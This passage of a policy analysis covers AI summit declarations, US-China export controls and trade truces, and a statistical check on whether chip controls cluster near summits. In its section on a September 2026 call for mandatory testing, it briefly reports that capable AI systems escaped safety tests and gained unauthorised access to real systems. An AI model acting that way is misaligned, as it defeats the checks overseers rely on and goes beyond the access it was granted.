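Bargains of this kind have a serious drawback, because a government that can exchange a new control for a concession has a reason to write new controls before each meeting. Some of the measures that the two governments held back at Busan may therefore have existed only because of the negotiations. The short extensions also leave companies uncertain. In November 2026, a Chinese firm half owned by a listed company could not be sure whether it could buy American goods without a licence in mid-January.

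### Trade as the real motive

Most of the evidence suggests that the two governments acted for reasons other than reducing the risks of AI, and none of it shows them cooperating to do so. China's commerce ministry cited economic and trade talks as the reason for its suspension. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) likewise connects the extension to negotiations over a broader trade deal. The suspended Chinese controls also cover industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, and the Affiliates Rule applies to listed companies in many industries. Neither government appears to have suspended a control in return for a promise about testing models or keeping them under human control.

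Bessent made the same distinction, saying that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". He added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In his view, the United States could talk to China about AI risks without slowing down. Raimondo had said something similar at Bletchley three years earlier.

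A defender of the leaders' meetings could answer that the trade truce made the AI talks possible. The incident channel and the trade arrangements came out of the same summit, and Bessent negotiated over both. By contrast, the Americans raised tariffs on the day of the 2024 Geneva talks, and the two sides agreed on nothing. The argument is probably partly right, because officials who meet regularly about trade can easily add a subject to the agenda. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw little breakthrough in September but valued the working groups for keeping disputes from escalating.

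However, the truce was also in force in May 2026, when Trump and Xi talked about AI in Beijing and signed nothing. A trade truce was therefore not enough to produce an agreement on AI. The September AI dialogue did not prevent the November chip controls either. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) described the September meeting as launching the dialogue but leaving the competition over technology unresolved.

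The objection about motive does not change the finding that diplomacy restrained these measures, because a suspended rule has the same effect whatever the reason. The objection does limit what organisers of the AI summits could learn from Busan. They could copy the expiry dates and insist on specific commitments, but they had no rare earths to offer, and no government has yet shown that it would give up a chip control in exchange for safer AI.

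## 2026: the New Delhi Declaration as a test of the pattern

India held the fourth AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, less than four months after Trump and Xi met in Busan. If the pattern of the first three summits continued, governments would endorse a text without commitments on chips or subsidies, at least one of them would use the occasion to promote a competitive measure, and none would give one up because of the summit. All three happened, as far as the public record shows. The United States unexpectedly signed, although it had refused to in Paris a year earlier and its AI policy had not changed since.

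### What governments endorsed

On Friday 20 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put off publishing the declaration for a day to gather more signatures. "We are just trying to maximise the number", he said, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). The declaration had more than 70 signatories, and he hoped to pass 80.

The published totals differ because countries kept joining. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives a total of 88 countries and organisations. The list from the Embassy of India, Belgrade has 89: 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. A later list, dated 24 February, adds Costa Rica and Guatemala, for a total of 91 (Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026)).

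The United States, China, the UK and Russia all endorsed the declaration, as did Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Turkey have not endorsed it. Six of the 28 did not endorse the Paris statement, but five of those six endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

These governments agreed to very little. Their only commitment is to keep "advancing our shared aspirations". They "take note" of six sets of proposals, including a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries could copy, and a network of scientific institutions. They use the word "voluntary" ten times. They never use the words "safety" or "risk", or the verb "resolve", which the Bletchley signatories used four times.

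The text comes closest to addressing chips when it recognises the importance of affordable access to "AI resources". A country that could not buy advanced chips might cite that sentence to Washington, but the charter that follows is meant to promote access "while respecting national laws", which include export controls.

### Why Washington signed this time

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by analysts who attended the summit, suggests that the United States may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global rules. That probably describes American policy correctly, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because both texts are non-binding and the New Delhi text only states this more often than the Paris Statement does.

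The contents differ more than the legal status does. American officials had reportedly objected to several subjects in the Paris text, and most of them are missing from the later one:

| Reported American objection | Paris Statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The United Nations | Several references to UN bodies and agreements | No mention |
| Inclusivity | In the title and throughout | No mention |
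| AI's environmental impact | Sustainable AI is a priority | Energy efficiency, and AI's growing demands on natural resources |
| Existential risk | No mention | No mention |

The declaration also includes things the Trump administration liked. The signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that enable innovation, and they promise to respect national sovereignty. MeriTalk, an American technology news site, noted that these points matched the administration's positions.

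India's relations with the United States offer another explanation. On the Friday, the two countries signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). India was also about to join an American supply-chain group. It would have been awkward for the United States to refuse to sign India's main summit text in the same week, and signing had no drawback.

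Britain, like the United States, signed the New Delhi Declaration. In Paris, Britain had objected to the treatment of global governance and national security. The New Delhi text contains even less on global governance, and on security it has only general remarks about the security of AI systems. Britain's signature strengthens the suspicion that it had been following Washington in Paris, though it may also have wanted to please India.

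### "We totally reject global governance of AI"

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. His speech makes it hard to see the US signature as a sign of new interest in international cooperation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He complained that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out. He also advised governments against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic", though a critic might describe the declaration his own government endorsed in the same way.

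The EU endorsed the same text as a way of "strengthening global AI governance" (European Commission, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India*, 2026). A document that two governments can sign for opposite reasons does not oblige either to change course.

Most of the speech was about selling American technology. Kratsios described Trump's 2025 action plan as a strategy for "winning the AI race" and reminded his hosts that Trump had dropped the AI Diffusion rule, which had put India in "a supposed second tier". He then announced several additions to the programme for exporting American AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists them:

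- The Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages of American technology it helps to sell.
- The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, would send technical staff to help buyers use the technology.
- The Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI, and other American agencies would offer loans and similar support.
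- The government's standards institute would help develop common standards for AI agents.

These are competitive measures, except perhaps for the standards work, and an American official announced them from the summit's platform, so they clearly "accompanied" the declaration. The link was closer than in Paris, where Vance announced no new measures.

Kratsios presented the exports as a route to "sovereignty", saying buyers would own their data centres, keep sensitive data at home and adapt American models to local languages. He reasonably argued that no country can build everything itself. But a country that depends on American chips also depends on American export licences for replacements and upgrades, and he offered no guarantee about those.

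### India joins Pax Silica

India joined Pax Silica on 20 February, while Vaishnaw was still collecting signatures, according to MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026). The US State Department had launched the group in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other goods that AI depends on. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* noted at the time that India was not among the first members.

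The founding declaration is also non-binding, but its purpose is narrower and members choose one another. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who would later convene the group's San Francisco meeting, was in the American delegation in New Delhi. In the same week, India hosted a summit on sharing AI's benefits with all humanity and joined a group meant to keep parts of the supply chain under the control of friendly countries. India's accession also counts as "accompanied". There is no sign that it changed the New Delhi Declaration, whose wording was nearly final ten days earlier.

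### Was the agreement bought with weak wording?

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She told AFP that the American endorsement, after the refusal in Paris, showed that the industry approved of the agenda.

Some evidence suggests that negotiators weakened the text. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group, reports that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. It also notes that "inclusivity" is missing from the text although it was a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address. The consultancy attributes such changes to "external pressure" but does not name a country.

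The EU also applied pressure, although the United States is the more obvious source of the declaration's cautious wording. Bertuzzi (2026), in *How India's AI summit prompted EU unease over new governance structures*, reported that Brussels had been uneasy about commitments implied in the draft and about new bodies that would duplicate the UN's work. The EU was expected to sign without backing those bodies, partly to avoid tension with an important trade partner. The frequent use of "voluntary" and "take note" may therefore owe as much to European support for the UN's leadership as to American opposition to putting any body in charge.

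The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft dated 10 February that is almost word for word the final text, so whoever asked for the changes did so early. Vaishnaw therefore used the extra day he took at the end to collect names, as he said.

India seems to have given up language that some government might have objected to, and the clearest example is the name of the safety project. To say that it removed binding commitments would be too strong, because no known draft contained any, and neither did earlier summit texts.

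India might have written a text about access and adoption even if the United States had stayed away. Governments of poorer countries often care more about getting AI than about restraining it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the UN consulted widely before its own AI meeting in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

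The content of the New Delhi Declaration probably followed American policy, though this is less certain than it is for the missing American signature in Paris. American policy changed in January 2025, and the declaration, the next summit text after Paris, left out most of what the new administration disliked. But India's preferences and European objections could have led to similar wording, and no document shows which of these influences decided it.

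### Three texts with fewer signatories

Later in 2026, smaller groups of governments signed three texts on AI. In each of them the signatories took on, or asked for, something more specific than in New Delhi:

| Text | Who signed | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai, July | 29 countries, in a project led by China | Founding a permanent organisation to help developing countries with AI |
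| Statement on frontier AI, 22 September | Leaders and ministers of 21 countries, and the European Commission | Mandatory testing before release, and possibly an international supervisor |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | The United States and nine partners | Protecting sensitive AI technology and infrastructure from hostile access |

Of the three, the two led by China and the United States build up rival groups of countries. The September statement is the only one whose main purpose is to restrain AI development, and neither country signed it.

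### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference of July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement at the next year's conference. The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The chair's statement, *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (Xinhua, 2026), calls it the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI.

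The organisation's stated job is to help developing countries catch up by improving their ability to innovate with AI, use it and govern it. Founding agreements usually create some duties, such as paying contributions, but nothing in the chair's description would limit the AI a member may build. The chair's wider conference statement also covers safety, but its requests are not conditions of membership. It calls for keeping AI under human control, and for leading companies to develop it prudently and put guardrails on large models.

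Tanner and colleagues describe the project as part of China's ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. China would object that the organisation is open to every country and follows the UN Charter. Both descriptions can be true, because a country can join without breaking with Washington, and China still gains from having the headquarters and much of the influence over the agenda. The conference's recommendations to the world again included China's domestic "AI Plus" policy, which China had promoted to other governments in 2025.

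### A call for mandatory testing

The Dutch government published the statement on frontier AI on 22 September 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*), the signatories included the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Singapore, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. They warned that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

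They wanted AI companies to test every frontier model before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to assess it. Governments would agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would consider a new body that could set standards, check compliance, and call states together when a model crossed an agreed capability threshold.

This goes well beyond anything in the four summit declarations. It also brings back the thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul but never produced, and the new body could not call such a meeting until someone defined them.

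The larger difficulty is that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel put the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. The signatories were therefore asking for restraint mainly from companies in countries that had not agreed to require it.

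By signing, the United States would have contradicted an order Trump issued on 2 June. Developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before release, but the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance. The other absences are harder to interpret, since some governments may not have been asked to sign. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, so he may have preferred not to commit to terms beforehand.

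The signatories could require tests of any model sold in their own countries, and the EU market is large enough that developers would take notice. But the EU had just postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Those rules mostly concern how companies use AI, in hiring for example, so the delay does not directly contradict the call for testing frontier models, but it suggests that the EU finds it easier to call for strict rules than to enforce them on time.

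### The San Francisco Declaration

By the summer of 2026, Pax Silica had grown to 24 signatories. Ten had joined at a summit in Washington in June, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. On 15 November, ten governments signed another text in San Francisco: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. All but Qatar had also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The newer members may not have been invited, since the meeting was a "founders retreat".

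According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agreed on two kinds of assets to protect: sensitive technology, and infrastructure such as ports, power networks and data systems. Sensitive technology means goods, software or know-how that could give a hostile buyer or thief a military or economic advantage. The signatories called for stronger enforcement of national rules that protect both, and proposed five working groups. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, described the aim as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

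This is close to the subject that governments had kept out of every AI summit. A group of countries can evidently agree on a text about who should get AI technology, at least when China is not taking part. That supports the earlier suspicion that the summits could include both rivals only by avoiding the subject.

The text is still weaker than an export control. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it imposes no immediate trade restrictions, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that it leaves open how governments will carry it out. Funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to give $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not determine from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

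The declaration does not name China, but Beijing had no doubt that it was aimed at China. The Chinese foreign ministry repeated that countries should not form "exclusive blocs" in AI, much like Xi's complaint before Bletchley. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs for everyone. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, though duplicating factories and suppliers does cost money.

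The editorial also cites a CSIS report that found many middle-sized powers are joining everything instead of choosing sides. The year's signatures support this finding. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and its president attended the Shanghai conference three weeks later. Australia and Singapore signed both the September call for testing and the San Francisco Declaration. Larger powers were more selective. The United States, the UK, Japan and India, four of the six that Stanciuc listed as absent in September, signed in San Francisco less than eight weeks later.

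Being an "aligned partner", in the declaration's words, did not bring easier access to chips. The day after Singapore signed, the United States announced the November chip controls, which added a licence requirement for Singapore.

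## Whether competitive measures cluster around summits

Several competitive measures from 2023 to 2025 came within days of an AI summit. Some would have fallen that close by chance, so the apparent pattern may not be a real one.

The table lists the main measures of 2023 to 2025 and gives the number of days between each one and the nearest of the three summits held in those years. "Probably unrelated" means that no document explains the measure's date and nothing connects that date to a summit.

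| Date | Measure | Days to nearest summit | Known reason for the date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | US tightens chip controls | 15 before Bletchley | Anniversary of the 2022 rule; APEC | Unrelated |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | 2 before Bletchley | Probably the summit | Accompanied, mainly as a safety measure |
| 1–2 November 2023 | British money for computing power | During Bletchley | The summit | Accompanied |
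| 14 May 2024 | US raises tariffs on Chinese chips | 7 before Seoul | End of a trade review | Unrelated |
| 21 May 2024 | French funding for AI | During Seoul | VivaTech fair | Unrelated |
| 22 May 2024 | House committee passes the ENFORCE Act | During Seoul | None on record | Probably unrelated |
| 23 May 2024 | South Korea's chip package | 1 after Seoul | None on record | Close to accompanied |
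| 24 May 2024 | China's third chip fund | 2 after Seoul | Roughly five-year cycle | Probably unrelated |
| 2 August 2024 | UK cancels computing funds | 72 after Seoul | New government's budget | Unrelated |
| 2 December 2024 | US controls on memory and chipmaking tools | 70 before Paris | Coming change of president | Unrelated |
| 3 December 2024 | China bans metal exports to the US | 69 before Paris | Reply to the US controls | Unrelated |
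| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion rule | 28 before Paris | End of Biden's term | Unrelated |
| 13 January 2025 | British AI plan | 28 before Paris | None on record | Probably unrelated |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump's executive order on AI | 18 before Paris | First week of a new presidency | Unrelated; the US refusal to sign followed it |
| 10 February 2025 | French investment pledges | During Paris | The summit | Accompanied |
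| 11 February 2025 | InvestAI | During Paris | The summit | Accompanied |
| 9 April 2025 | US requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | 57 after Paris | None on record | Probably unrelated |
| 9 April 2025 | EU action plan | 57 after Paris | None on record | Continued InvestAI |
| 13 May 2025 | US drops the AI Diffusion rule | 91 after Paris | Compliance due two days later | Unrelated |
| 23 July 2025 | US action plan | 162 after Paris | 180-day deadline | Unrelated |
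| 26 July 2025 | Chinese action plan | 165 after Paris | Shanghai conference | Unrelated |
| 30 September 2025 | US Affiliates Rule | 231 after Paris | None on record | Probably unrelated; a leaders' meeting later restrained it |

No one has shown that an AI summit restrained any of these measures. The closest case is the British cancellation, which came ten weeks after the country signed at Seoul. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey, the new Labour government withdrew £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised, with £500 million of it for a national programme of AI computing power and £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers said the previous government had not properly funded the promises. They still favoured competition, since five months later they promised to expand public computing power twentyfold.

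### The odds for American chip controls

Suppose a measure counts as near a summit if it came between 14 days before the summit's first day and 14 days after its last. Each summit lasted two days, so each window is 30 days long. The three windows cover 90 of the 1,096 days from 2023 to 2025, or 8.2 per cent. With 30 days on either side, they cover 186 days, or 17 per cent.

The United States made four major changes to tighten its chip controls in those years, on 17 October 2023, 2 December 2024, 13 January 2025 and 9 April 2025. None of these dates falls in the narrow windows. If the dates were random, that would happen 71 per cent of the time.

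Two of the four, October 2023 and January 2025, fall in the wide windows. The chance of at least two doing so at random is easiest to find by subtraction:

- The chance that all four miss the windows is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83, or 47.5 per cent.
- The chance that exactly one falls inside is 4 × 0.17 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83, or 38.9 per cent.
- That leaves about 14 per cent for two or more.

About one random calendar in seven would be at least this clustered. This is too common to be good evidence of a link, but four measures are too few to rule one out. If BIS had issued the December 2024 controls six weeks later, three of the four measures would have been in the wide windows, and the chance of that on a random calendar is below 2 per cent.

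The choice of window matters just as much. With 27 days on either side instead of 30, only the October 2023 rule counts, and at least one of four measures would fall that close to a summit by chance 49 per cent of the time. With 60 days, three of the four count, and the probability of at least three doing so by chance is 11 per cent. There is no strong reason to prefer any one of these windows.

Whether a rule falls inside a window can depend on which of its dates is used. BIS announced the October 2023 chip rule 15 days before Bletchley, just outside the narrow window, but published the text in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 25 October, which is inside. The controls on Nvidia's best chips took effect on 23 October, also inside the window, and the rest of the rule took effect on 17 November, 15 days after the summit and therefore outside. Xi announced his AI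 governance initiative one day after BIS announced the chip rule, which puts it just inside the narrow window.

The calculation also assumes that a measure is equally likely to be issued on any day, which is false. In 2025 BIS reportedly held back export controls on China during tariff talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). GAO's *Export Controls* adds that BIS took the risk of stockpiling into account when it decided how to publish its main chip rules.

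The pace of rule-making changed too. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the American law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes BIS as relatively inactive for most of the first year and a half of Trump's second term. If one counts only the days before Trump took office, two of three major tightenings fall in the wide windows, and the chance drops from 14 to 8 per cent. That still isn't strong evidence, but it shows how much the answer depends on the choice of period, which a reader might not notice.

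If American officials had been holding back chip rules until a summit ended, some of those rules should have appeared in the following weeks. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) lists no chip-control notice in the 30 days after any of the three summits. The first notice after Paris, which added 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, came out on 28 March 2025, 45 days after the summit ended. The CRS list is short, so this could easily be chance, and the timing would not reveal a rule that officials dropped altogether.

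### The cluster of May 2024

Nine of the 22 measures in the table fall in the narrow windows, where chance would put about two. Many of the measures are in the table only because they happened near a summit, so the odds of that many falling there by chance, roughly 1 in 30,000 by the same arithmetic, are worthless as evidence of clustering.

The problem is worst for the Seoul summit. Five of the nine measures date from 14 to 24 May 2024, and those days get far closer attention than most of that year because the summit took place then. A House committee vote in September 2024 on a bill that never became law would probably not have made the list.

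Periods without a summit can look just as busy. Abu Dhabi launched an AI investment firm with a target of $100 billion on 11 March 2024, and India announced a $1.25 billion AI programme six days later (both dates are from Stanford HAI). Between those dates, India dropped a plan to require companies to get government approval before launching new models. The next AI summit was two months away, but if one had taken place that week, all three would have looked like responses to it.

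### Counting from lists that other people made

The remedy is to start with a list compiled for another purpose, decide which entries are competitive measures, and only then look at the summit dates. Stanford HAI's annual reports contain such lists, in which a committee picks the year's most significant AI policy events worldwide.

The list for 2024 has 25 entries, and eight are competitive measures: the programmes in Abu Dhabi and India, spending plans in Singapore, Canada and Saudi Arabia, China's chip fund, an American task force on data centres, and the December export controls. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 30 entries for 2025, and seven are competitive measures: Trump's January order, the American and Chinese July plans, a European strategy for AI in science, the Genesis Mission (an American programme to speed up science with AI), Pax Silica, and a December order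 against state AI laws.

One of the 15 measures, China's chip fund, falls in the narrow windows around Seoul and Paris, compared with 1.2 expected by chance. Two fall in the wide windows, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. Including some of the measures is debatable, since China's July plan was milder than the others and the December order mainly concerned domestic law. But none of the doubtful measures is within 30 days of a summit, so stricter or looser selection criteria would hardly change the result.

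The results are less consistent across lists of chip controls. The Congressional Research Service cites 12 official notices from January 2023 to September 2025 and groups them by period into seven entries. *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025), by the Chinese business publisher Caixin, lists controls in eight separate months from 2023 to 2025 and includes Japanese and Dutch measures as well as American ones. The next table compares the results for the wide windows.

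| What is counted | Total | In the wide windows | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major US chip tightenings | 4 | 2 | 14% |
| US notices, one by one | 12 | 5 | 4% |
| The same notices, grouped by period | 7 | 2 | 34% |
| US, Japanese and Dutch controls, by month | 8 | 2 | 40% |
| Worldwide competitive measures, 2024 and 2025 | 15 | 2 | 75% |

The 4 per cent in the second row, a result researchers often call significant, comes from counting one decision several times. BIS published three notices for its October 2023 package, and all three fell in the window because they were part of the same decision. Grouping the notices removes the apparent clustering.

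The last row is the best available estimate, because it covers many countries and nobody chose the entries with this question in mind. But it includes only fifteen measures, so even if governments acted twice as often near summits, a count of two or fewer would come up about one time in seven. The committee's lists may also miss spending announced at summits, since they include the Paris summit but not InvestAI. Adding InvestAI, the French pledges and South Korea's chip package by hand would raise the narrow count from one to four, but it would also bring back the selection problem, because those measures would be chosen for having happened near a summit.

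AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, is one of two policy databases that would allow a larger count. It contains more than 1,000 documents, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* says that AGORA records when governments proposed and enacted each one. It covers U.S. federal laws and regulations since 2020 fairly fully, but other countries only as its staff get to them, so a count would mostly test American policy. It includes only documents that deal directly with AI, so a chip fund such as China's would probably be missing.

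Digital Policy Alert covers a better spread of countries. According to its *Activity Tracker*, it follows the G20, the EU's members and Switzerland, including China and South Korea but not Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. Its entries need checking, though. *African Union, European Union, G20, G7, and United Nations adopted Statement* attributes the Paris Statement to the G7 and G20, although the United States and the UK belong to both and refused to sign. Digital Policy Alert also dates the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion rule to 12 May 2025, a day before BIS announced it.

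A careful study would fix the window and the type of date in advance, group linked notices, and have two people classify the documents without seeing the dates. It could then shift all three summit dates by the same number of days and repeat the count for many such shifts. That would show whether the count is unusually high around the real dates, without assuming that governments are equally active all year.

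### Pageantry, nationalism and a diverted process

Analysts of the summits mostly studied what governments did there rather than the timing of competitive measures. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) described the summits as "pageantry" in a contest between governments, companies and international bodies to set the rules for AI. Writing four months before the Paris summit, Csernatoni correctly predicted that France would play down safety in favour of growth.

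Describing the declarations as symbolic fits the evidence well, since no government is known to have changed a competitive measure because of one. The idea of a race to regulate fits less well, because most of the measures in the table concern chips and money, and by 2025 the United States was campaigning against AI rules rather than trying to write them first. Csernatoni also worries that symbolic gestures hide the need for binding agreements. Yet the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, produced a binding treaty on AI in the same period, so the summits did not prevent one. The treaty's coverage of national security is unclear, which suggests that a binding agreement might not have covered the chip controls either.

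DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) concluded that nationalism had prevailed over multilateralism in Paris. It has plenty of evidence, including Macron's appeal to "European and French patriotism" and Vance's speech. It also reports that the American delegation wanted the Statement to criticise China, but the final text did not include the criticism. If so, the United States tried unsuccessfully to bring its rivalry with China into a summit text.

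Governments were putting national advantage first before the Paris summit, so the dates do not support the idea that Paris was the turning point. The United States had tightened its chip controls two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and South Korea presented its chip package the day after the Seoul summit. In Paris, governments became more open about this priority. DGA Group understood from senior figures that India would restore "safety" to the next summit's title, but India called it the AI Impact Summit.

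RUSI thought a useful process was lost in Paris. Its commentary lists three aims from Bletchley: better science on the risks of frontier AI, a place for companies to present and improve their safety frameworks, and cooperation on dangers that cross borders. France sidelined the first two. CSIS found that many companies had kept their Seoul promises, but none presented its framework at the Paris summit, where they promoted products instead.

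This account of the damage to safety work is convincing. But none of the three aims involved chip controls or subsidies, so the summit process was not restraining either of them before Paris. If Paris had kept to the Bletchley agenda, the safety discussions would probably have been better, but governments would probably have adopted the same competitive measures.

RUSI advised against steering the next summit back to safety. It recommended separate talks on the most advanced models, partly because the United States would find a narrow subject easier to accept. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The United States signed the broad and vague New Delhi Declaration but not the narrower September statement on testing frontier models. However, it agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents, which is narrower still. Its decisions may have depended on how much each text required of American companies.

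### Summits as an occasion for announcements

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University observes that hosts shape a summit's programme and guests use the summit as a "hook" for their own initiatives. This is the least dramatic reading of the table and the one that fits it best. Belfield's example is Biden's executive order, issued two days before Bletchley. The British computing money, the French pledges, InvestAI and the American export offers in New Delhi also fit.

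In these announcements, governments promised money, technology or help, with the partial exception of Biden's order. No government has used an AI summit to announce an export control. A minister who promises investment in front of foreign leaders and company executives attracts attention and perhaps more investors, while a new control would embarrass the host and might drive a guest away. Officials can also easily move a spending announcement by a few weeks.

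Some announcements can cluster at summits even though competitive measures in general do not, because a summit influences when a government presents a plan but not necessarily whether it has one.

Summit hosts find it easier to announce funding than rules. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, wanted three things from the Paris summit: a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a scheme to pay for computing power in developing countries, and a world organisation to set binding AI standards. The fund came closest to happening, as Current AI. The Statement did not create the standards organisation.

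The benefit to hosts may also explain why the summits have continued despite criticism. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end. Governments have since volunteered to host them until 2028.

### Slow influence through institutes and companies

Counting the days between summits and competitive measures cannot detect an influence that takes years to appear. A defender of the declarations could argue that they created institutions and habits that will gradually change how governments compete.

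Safety institutes are the strongest part of this argument. The United States and the UK set up theirs around the time of Bletchley, and nine more governments, counting the EU, had pledged institutes by the Seoul summit, according to Stanford HAI. Canada's was part of a competitive measure, a CA$2.4 billion package announced in April 2024, five months after Bletchley, to "secure Canada's AI advantage". No document proves that Bletchley gave Canada the idea for an institute, but the timing and the subject both fit.

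Company commitments may have had a similar effect. At Seoul, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and most of them did. Sixteen months later, in September 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. The law turned the voluntary promise into something close to a legal duty in the state where many of the leading companies are based. The summit may be only partly responsible, because California's legislature had already passed a tougher safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed.

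The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency gives some reason to be patient with the AI summits. Belfield points out that the agency's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The agency now has 178 member states and carries out intrusive inspections. By that standard, three years is far too short to judge the summits. But unlike the agency, the summits have no treaty, inspectors or permanent secretariat.

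A theory that predicts only later results must still be testable. This one would lose support if the institutes came to serve national competition, which has partly happened in the United States, where the renamed institute also assesses Chinese models and the state of the AI race. It would also lose support if companies weakened their frameworks whenever a rival moved faster, or if governments that took no part in the summits adopted the same safety laws at the same time.

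Even success on safety would not prove that governments were holding back on competition. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying of China in December 2023, a month after she spoke at Bletchley, "No way are we going to let them catch up". Her department, which also housed the AI Safety Institute, could evidently work on both safe AI and slowing China down without either effort affecting the other.

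If the declarations had influenced competition itself, at least one competitive measure would include safety terms. Belfield proposes letting only countries that follow agreed safety rules for frontier AI import the most advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to keep their promises. The AI Diffusion rule came closest to this, but it tied access to chips to protection against theft and diversion, not to safety tests. No government is known to have made a chip licence depend on a country's AI safety record.
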